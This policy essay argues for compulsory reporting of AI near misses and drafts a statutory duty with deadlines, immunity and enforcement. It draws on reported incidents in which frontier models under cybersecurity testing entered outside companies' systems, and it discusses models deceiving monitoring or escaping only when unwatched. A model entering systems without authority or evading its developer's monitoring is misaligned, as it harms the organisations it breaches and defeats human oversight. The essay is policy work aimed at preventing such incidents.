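|---|---|---|
| INPO-style report | Every member developer, and Irregular | Late October or November, at INPO's 1989 pace |
| Post-sale duty on Irregular | Customers that used the same tests | Within a reasonable time after 27 July |
| Part 21's rule for suppliers | The same customers | By 3 August, if Irregular could not evaluate the fault |
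| California's SB 53 | Probably nobody | No date |
| European Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | By 29 July for Anthropic's incidents |
| No rule (what happened) | OpenAI, then Meta and Google; everyone else from Anthropic's post | 29 July; late July; 30 July |

The INPO date assumes that an AI body would take three to four months to analyse an event, as INPO did after the 1989 power loss at the Brunswick plant. That would have been slow, but the body would have alerted members that had never hired Irregular and later asked them what they had done in response. A modern version should send a short warning first and the analysis later.

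A post-sale duty would have achieved little beyond what Irregular did anyway. It might not have applied, because Irregular sold testing, which looks more like a service than a product. If it did apply, a court could ask whether Irregular should have noticed the April incident. If the court found that it should have, Irregular might be liable for harm in May, but that finding would not have produced a warning in April. Anthropic had no post-sale duty to its rivals.

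At most, current AI law would have required the companies to report the incidents to governments. The companies reported no injury or deception of a developer, so California's definition probably did not cover the incidents. The European date is based on the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and it holds only if the Code covers models under test. Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has not. Google said it had notified authorities but did not specify which. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

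Voluntary action therefore worked faster than most of these rules would have. News of the fault still took five days to get from Anthropic's reviewers to OpenAI. Google's rivals didn't get its account until September, and might have waited longer without a newspaper's involvement.

### Whether near-miss reports should be compulsory

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum argued that companies should generally share near misses voluntarily, and that reporting should be compulsory only for events that meet a precise threshold. It feared that a broad rule would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague wording differently. It also warned that short deadlines set on the assumption that the developer has already found the cause produce unreliable reports.

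GovAI took the opposite position on 18 September, after the summer's incidents. It made seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
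6. Try out "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The fourth recommendation matters more in AI than in aviation. An airline knows which aircraft it flew, but a company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

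The Forum is right that a rule covering every anomaly would be useless. In a cybersecurity test, a model tries to break into systems, so almost every run contains something alarming. But a narrower rule would produce few reports. Anthropic's search of 141,006 runs found three incidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) identified 19 events in a separate test in July, most of them involving one developer's models. If developers could group events with the same cause into one report, the four companies' cases would have produced a handful of reports. Everyday use might produce many more, because customers run far more agents than testers do. The reporting threshold would therefore need regular review.

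The two organisations also disagree about who should decide whether a near miss is worth sharing. Google said it did not need to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Another developer would want to study a model that stops after entering three companies' systems, though Google's description of how Gemini behaved may be fair. Under a voluntary system, Google could decide alone whether to share such an incident.

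Google may have told the Forum's other members privately, but outsiders cannot easily find out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the use of the Forum's sharing agreement as unclear. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account of the incidents mentions the agreement, although both companies are Forum members.

The best evidence for sharing comes from the days after 21 July. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour, and within three days Anthropic had found a fault dating back to at least April. Both companies acted voluntarily, as the Forum could point out, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than a company whose victims had noticed nothing. If OpenAI had warned others about the irregular activity it detected in May, Anthropic might have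 searched two months sooner, though nobody can know how much OpenAI understood at the time.

CSET proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, with a separate channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. This is better than relying on compulsory or voluntary reporting alone. Voluntary exchange suits techniques for bypassing safeguards and early research findings, because companies benefit from trading them. It is less reliable when a model has entered someone else's systems, because the company whose report would teach others the most also has the most reason to withhold it. Developers should have to report those incidents even if nobody was hurt.

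### A draft duty

The clauses below use "the Office" for whichever agency receives the reports.

1. Trigger: A developer, host or testing contractor must report when it reasonably suspects that a frontier model has entered a computer system without authority, disabled or deceived its developer's monitoring, or gained access that its developer meant to withhold. This applies during training, testing, internal use and sale, whether or not anyone suffered harm. One report may cover every event with the same cause.
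2. Recipients: The reporter must notify the Office and any organisation whose systems the model entered. A developer must also notify the customers and hosts of the same model, and a contractor must notify other customers of the same tool or test. The Office must forward the notice to every registered frontier developer and testing contractor, and publish a version for holders of open weights.
3. Content: The notice must identify the model and its version, the task, the safeguards in use, the control that failed and how the reporter discovered the failure. It must describe a way to check for the same fault. It must leave out victims' names, working attack methods and details of how the developer trained the model.
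4. Deadlines: The reporter must warn the organisation that the model entered within 24 hours and everyone else within 72 hours. The Office must forward the notice within three working days of receiving it. The reporter must send a full analysis within 60 days.
5. Confidentiality: Recipients may use the notice only for safety and security. Public records laws do not apply to it, but the Office must publish an anonymous account within 90 days.
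6. Immunity: Neither the Office nor a private claimant may use the notice as evidence of fault. They may prove the same facts in other ways. Sending or receiving a notice does not breach antitrust law, but companies may not exchange prices or release dates.
7. Proof of action: Within 30 days, each registered recipient must tell the Office whether it looked for the fault, what it found and what it changed. Independent auditors must check a sample of the answers.
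8. Remedy: The Office may fine a company that reports late or does not reply. A registered recipient may ask a court to order the Office to send an overdue notice. An organisation whose systems a model entered may recover losses that a timely warning would have prevented.

The draft's trigger avoids the phrase "loss of control" because developers could argue about its meaning. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident in the federal bill, without requiring an injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. But Anthropic stresses that its models used an open connection and did not break out, so a lawyer could argue that Anthropic never lost control. Under the draft, a model's unauthorized entry into a system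 is enough to trigger the duty.

The commentary also warns that a company can reduce its reports by training a model not to escape or by unintentionally training it to escape only when nobody is watching. A reporting rule cannot remove this serious risk. The draft also requires developers to report when a model deceives their monitoring, but they can only report deception they discover.

According to the same commentary, the FRONTIER Act as introduced requires a notice to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless regulations add more. A developer could not use that information to find a fault in its own tests. The Record contrasts Irregular's account with UK AISI's report on its own incidents. UK AISI named the models, counted and described the events, said when it detected them and promised an independent review.

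Irregular's account could also mislead another developer. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic described incidents in three. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and called the repair "very straightforward", according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He had still released few technical details. A method of checking for the fault would have been more useful to other developers than his explanation.

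The 72-hour notice does not have to give the cause, which the developer has 60 days to determine. This addresses the Forum's complaint about premature reports.

A warning can also help attackers exploit the flaw it describes. If fifty companies receive instructions for defeating a safeguard, one of them may leak the instructions, and nobody can repair every copy of an open model. Under Clause 3, a report therefore includes a way to detect the fault but not a working attack. The two are often easy to separate. For example, telling developers to check whether their isolated tests can reach the internet gives a hacker almost no help. If a check would reveal the attack, the Office should be able to delay sharing that part while developers make repairs. Similarly, security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

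**Trade secrets** need similar treatment. A rival can look for a fault without knowing how the developer trained its model, so the notice leaves that out. The statute should also specify what the Office will forward, so that companies know in advance. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets that the government had promised to protect, but not for disclosing data that the company submitted after the law clearly allowed disclosure.

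The fear of liability is harder to answer, because a candid notice could be the best evidence against the company that wrote it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours for companies that take part and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Clause 6 protects the notice but not the conduct it describes, much as the FAA's promise to pilots does. A wider immunity would leave victims to pay for a developer's mistake. In August, Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's question about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action. Those organisations should keep any claim they have.

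The replies under clause 7, modelled on the NRC's Bulletins, would show the Office whether recipients had acted on a notice and how common a fault is.

Under these deadlines, Anthropic's first suspicions on 23 July would have required it to send a notice by 26 July, a Sunday, and the Office would have forwarded it by 29 July. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July, so the notice would have reached it little sooner, if at all. The deadlines would have affected Google more. If Irregular told Google as late as 31 July, Google's notice would have been due on 3 August and other developers would have had it by 6 August, six weeks before Google confirmed the incidents.

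### Wording that a court can enforce

Each of these clauses deals with onward sharing, but they give other developers very different rights:

| Wording | Can a court order the Office to send the notice? | Is the Office immune from a damages suit? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Office may share incident reports with other developers." | No | Almost certainly |
| "The Office must share any report that it determines is significant to other developers." | Only after it has made that determination | Probably, until then |
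| "The Office must send each notice to every registered developer within three working days of receiving it." | Yes | Probably not, if it misses the deadline |

The strict-looking wording in the middle row has the same weakness as the 1974 nuclear statute, because an agency that never considers a report does not have to share it.

Because the deadline is fixed, the Office has no discretion over it, so if the Office were a federal agency, the discretionary function exception would not protect it when it missed the date. A developer that sued would still have to show that a private person would be liable under state law for a similar failure to notify, and that an earlier notice would have prevented its loss. A developer that received the notice two days late could rarely show this, but one that never received it and had the same kind of incident months later would have a much better case.

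A state agency is subject to its own state's law. In California, a public body that fails to perform a mandatory duty can be liable unless it proves that it used reasonable diligence. It can be liable only for the kind of injury the duty was designed to prevent, so the statute should state that the duty exists to protect other developers and their customers as well as the public. Otherwise, the agency could argue that the reports were only for the government's use.

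Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act shows that lawmakers are willing to set a deadline for passing on incident reports. It would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. But a developer that suffered the same failure could hardly claim that the deadline existed for its benefit unless lawmakers added developers to the list of recipients.

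A strict deadline might force the Office to forward dangerous information before understanding it. The statute could let the head of the Office withhold specific technical details for up to 90 days by signing a written statement of reasons. The Office would still have to send the rest of the notice on time. A court could review the written reasons, which it could not do if the Office withheld the details without explanation.

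A developer could get a court order before an accident only if it knew that there was a notice to ask for. The Office should therefore publish a running list showing only the date of each report, the type of event and the date the Office forwarded the notice. If a report went a week without a forwarding date, any registered developer could go to court.
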